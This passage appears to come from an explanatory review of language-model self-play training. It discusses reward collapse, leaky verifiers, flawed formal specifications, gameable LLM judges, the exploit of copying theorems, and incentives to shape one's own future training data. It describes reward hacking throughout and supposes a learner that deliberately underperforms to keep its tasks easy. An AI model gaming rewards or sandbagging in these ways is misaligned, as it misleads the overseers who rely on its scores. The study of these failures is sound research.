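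The proposer's reward can't reverse the collapse either. Once the solver is wrong about everything, the proposer earns the full reward of 1 for any task, so nothing favours tasks that might help the solver recover.

They did not test their explanation separately, and the results on the twin task complicate it. The run whose proposer used true outputs ended at 0.38 on that task, compared with 0.18 for the run whose proposer used its own claims. The paradox concerns how fast runs collapse on coding, and it might not hold more widely.

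The researchers also weakened the filter in runs where neither role used true outputs, letting through a fixed share of the programs that should have failed the check. At 5%, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on the coding test fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at 20%, then dropped to 0.004 at 40%. A broader average over several tests stayed slightly above its starting value even at 40%, so it did not reveal that the model had almost completely failed at the task it was practising.

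Starting with a strict filter and relaxing it later didn't help. A run that switched to a 5% leak after 150 steps had an accuracy of 0.481 at step 500, compared with 0.686 for a run that stayed strict. Since a 5% leak from the beginning had done almost no harm, the timing of the leak may matter, or results may vary a lot between runs.

A strict filter can also leave the solver with few new tasks to learn from. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the pool. The solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, improved more slowly by reusing stored tasks until about step 440, and then stopped improving.

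### Lost skills and changed goals

None of these collapses shows goal misgeneralization. The unfiltered coding models also failed at writing programs and at working out a program's input, which suggests a broad loss of skill. The reward on ambiguous programs had become close to noise for solvers trained on true outputs. Solvers rewarded for self-agreement earned almost the maximum training reward, so their failure was reward misspecification.

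Self-play could preserve a proxy goal or a bad habit even when the reward is correct. Suppose a solver has learned to use every number in a word problem, because every number mattered in its early practice. A problem with an irrelevant number would expose the habit. But if the solver always gets such problems wrong, s is 0 and the usual reward gives the proposer nothing for writing them. The validity check in *Skill Self-Play* would also reject them, since the solver's most common answer would differ from the proposer's correct one. When one model plays both roles, the proposer may share the habit and supply the wrong answer.

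An independent check that a task is solvable would avoid this problem, as a path-finding program does for mazes. If running a program gives one definite output, the task has an answer, so the proposer could be rewarded for it even when the solver always fails. No one appears to have tested whether self-play with such a check corrects proxy goals.

### Proofs instead of tests

Formal verification is the strictest check on answers. In *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025), the proposer writes a mathematical specification of what a program must do, and the solver writes the program together with a proof. If the verifier accepts them, the program meets the specification for every permitted input, whereas unit tests check only some inputs. The verifier sometimes rejects correct programs, so the researchers did not penalize rejected solutions and trained only on accepted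 ones.

Their proposer doesn't learn from a reward. Its prompt contains 12 earlier problems, each labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible according to the solver's recent success, and an instruction to write a new problem at a given level. This gave only loose control over difficulty. The solver succeeded on 55% of attempts at problems meant to be easy and 36% of attempts at those meant to be hard.

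A 3-billion-parameter model that started from one collection of problems and trained on verified generated programs solved 25% of a separate set on its first attempt, compared with 11% for a model trained only on the starting collection. When Wilf and colleagues trained on all generated programs without verifying them, the model again solved 11%. Removing the difficulty labels lowered the score by only about two points, and always showing the proposer the same examples lowered it by about five. In this system, checking solutions mattered much more than matching difficulty.

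Sound proofs prevent the verifier from accepting programs that violate their specification, but the reward can still be faulty if the specification is wrong, because the verifier can't check whether it expresses what anyone wanted. For example, if a specification requires a program to return a sorted list but doesn't require the list to contain the original items, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The verifier would accept that program, and training would reinforce it.

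Many tasks, such as writing or open-ended research, have no automatic verifier, so another language model usually has to judge the answers. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* and found that most work concerns domains where a program can check answers. They also built 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead a judge. GPT-5.1 chose the better answer in 54% of them, or 75% when it had a written list of criteria. A solver trained against such a judge could earn reward for style.

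### Rewarding tasks for where they move the solver

*CompassPlay* rewards the proposer for tasks that should improve the solver on a set of reference problems. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would alter its error on a problem fastest. Let g be the gradient for a verified solution to the new task and g<sub>ref</sub> the gradient for the reference problems. A small training step of size η on the new task lowers the reference error by about

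η ⟨g, g<sub>ref</sub>⟩,

where the brackets denote the inner product. This quantity also grows when g is merely large, so the proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Two tasks that the solver gets right half the time can therefore earn very different rewards.

In coding self-play with 32 mathematics problems as the reference, the method beat Absolute Zero's difficulty reward by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics, averaged over three runs. The mathematics results varied considerably between runs. The method also needed about a third more computing time. With equal computing time, its advantage fell to about one point on coding and less than one on mathematics.

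The new reward led to a new exploit. In theorem proving, the researchers showed the proposer a theorem that the solver had already proved, and used that proof as the reference instead of separate reference problems. The proposer could then easily get a matching gradient by copying the theorem. By the 75th round, 96% of the new theorems that qualified for the reward were close copies, many with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty kept copies below 0.5% for most of the rest of training. With this correction, the solver had proved 2,031 of the 3,323 theorems after 150 rounds, compared with 2,010 under a difficulty reward. It reached 2,010 with 40% less computing time, though each result comes from one run.

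The reference problems also limit what this reward can correct. If no reference word problem contains an irrelevant number, a task that strengthens the habit of using every number could still match the reference gradient. The designer would still have to think to include problems that distinguish the habit from the intended method.

### When a learner can influence its own data

In all these systems, what the model does now affects what it trains on later, so it might learn to steer its future tasks toward ones that earn high reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied the general problem with small networks, before language model self-play existed in this form. Their main example is a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by making its audience easier to predict.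 They call the incentive to change the audience hidden if the learner behaves as though it weren't there, and revealed if the learner would come to act on it given enough capacity and training.

In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its previous choice affects its current reward.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
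| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the immediate reward by 0.5 and raises the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The designers wanted an agent that considers only its immediate reward, so they wanted it to defect. In a second test, a network predicted two random numbers and could make the first easier to predict in future by predicting the second less accurately.

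Ordinary training almost never produced the unwanted behaviour. It often appeared when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The reward was the same, and each learner still updated only on its immediate reward. But learners that had acted to increase their future rewards scored well when the outer loop compared them, so it copied them. Larger populations and more frequent comparisons made the behaviour more common.

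Cooperation didn't strictly require an outer loop. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating in three of five runs although it ignored future reward. It seldom changed its choice, so when it cooperated, it had mostly cooperated the time before too, and it attributed the benefit of the previous choice to the current one.

In a simulated news service, population-based training made the recommender more accurate and also shifted users' interests faster and further. The extra shift occurred only with learners that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that less accurate ones could not exploit the incentive.

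The proposed fix, context swapping, moves the learners between copies of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates then benefits whichever learner arrives next, so it gains no advantage in the comparison. Context swapping brought the unwanted behaviour close to its ordinary level in both simple tests, though small populations with very frequent comparisons still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in the news simulation.

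A model that both proposes and solves tasks could face a similar trade-off. Suppose writing an easy task lowers its proposer reward by 0.5 but later raises its solver reward by 1. If training updates each role only on its own immediate reward, the proposer should keep writing hard tasks. A process that compared whole models by their total reward could favour models that write easy tasks. A learner might also keep its future tasks easy by deliberately performing below its ability.

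Developers can create such an outer loop without intending to, by running several versions and keeping the best. In the experiments by Pu and colleagues, the collapsed self-agreement solvers had nearly perfect training rewards, so choosing by training reward could easily have selected one of them. Choosing by accuracy on separate problems would have avoided that mistake. Developers could also train each solver on tasks written by a different copy of the model, as context swapping suggests, so that a copy that writes easy tasks helps its competitors instead of itself. Nobody seems to have tried this in language model self-play, and the failure in the news simulation is a reason to test it before relying on it.
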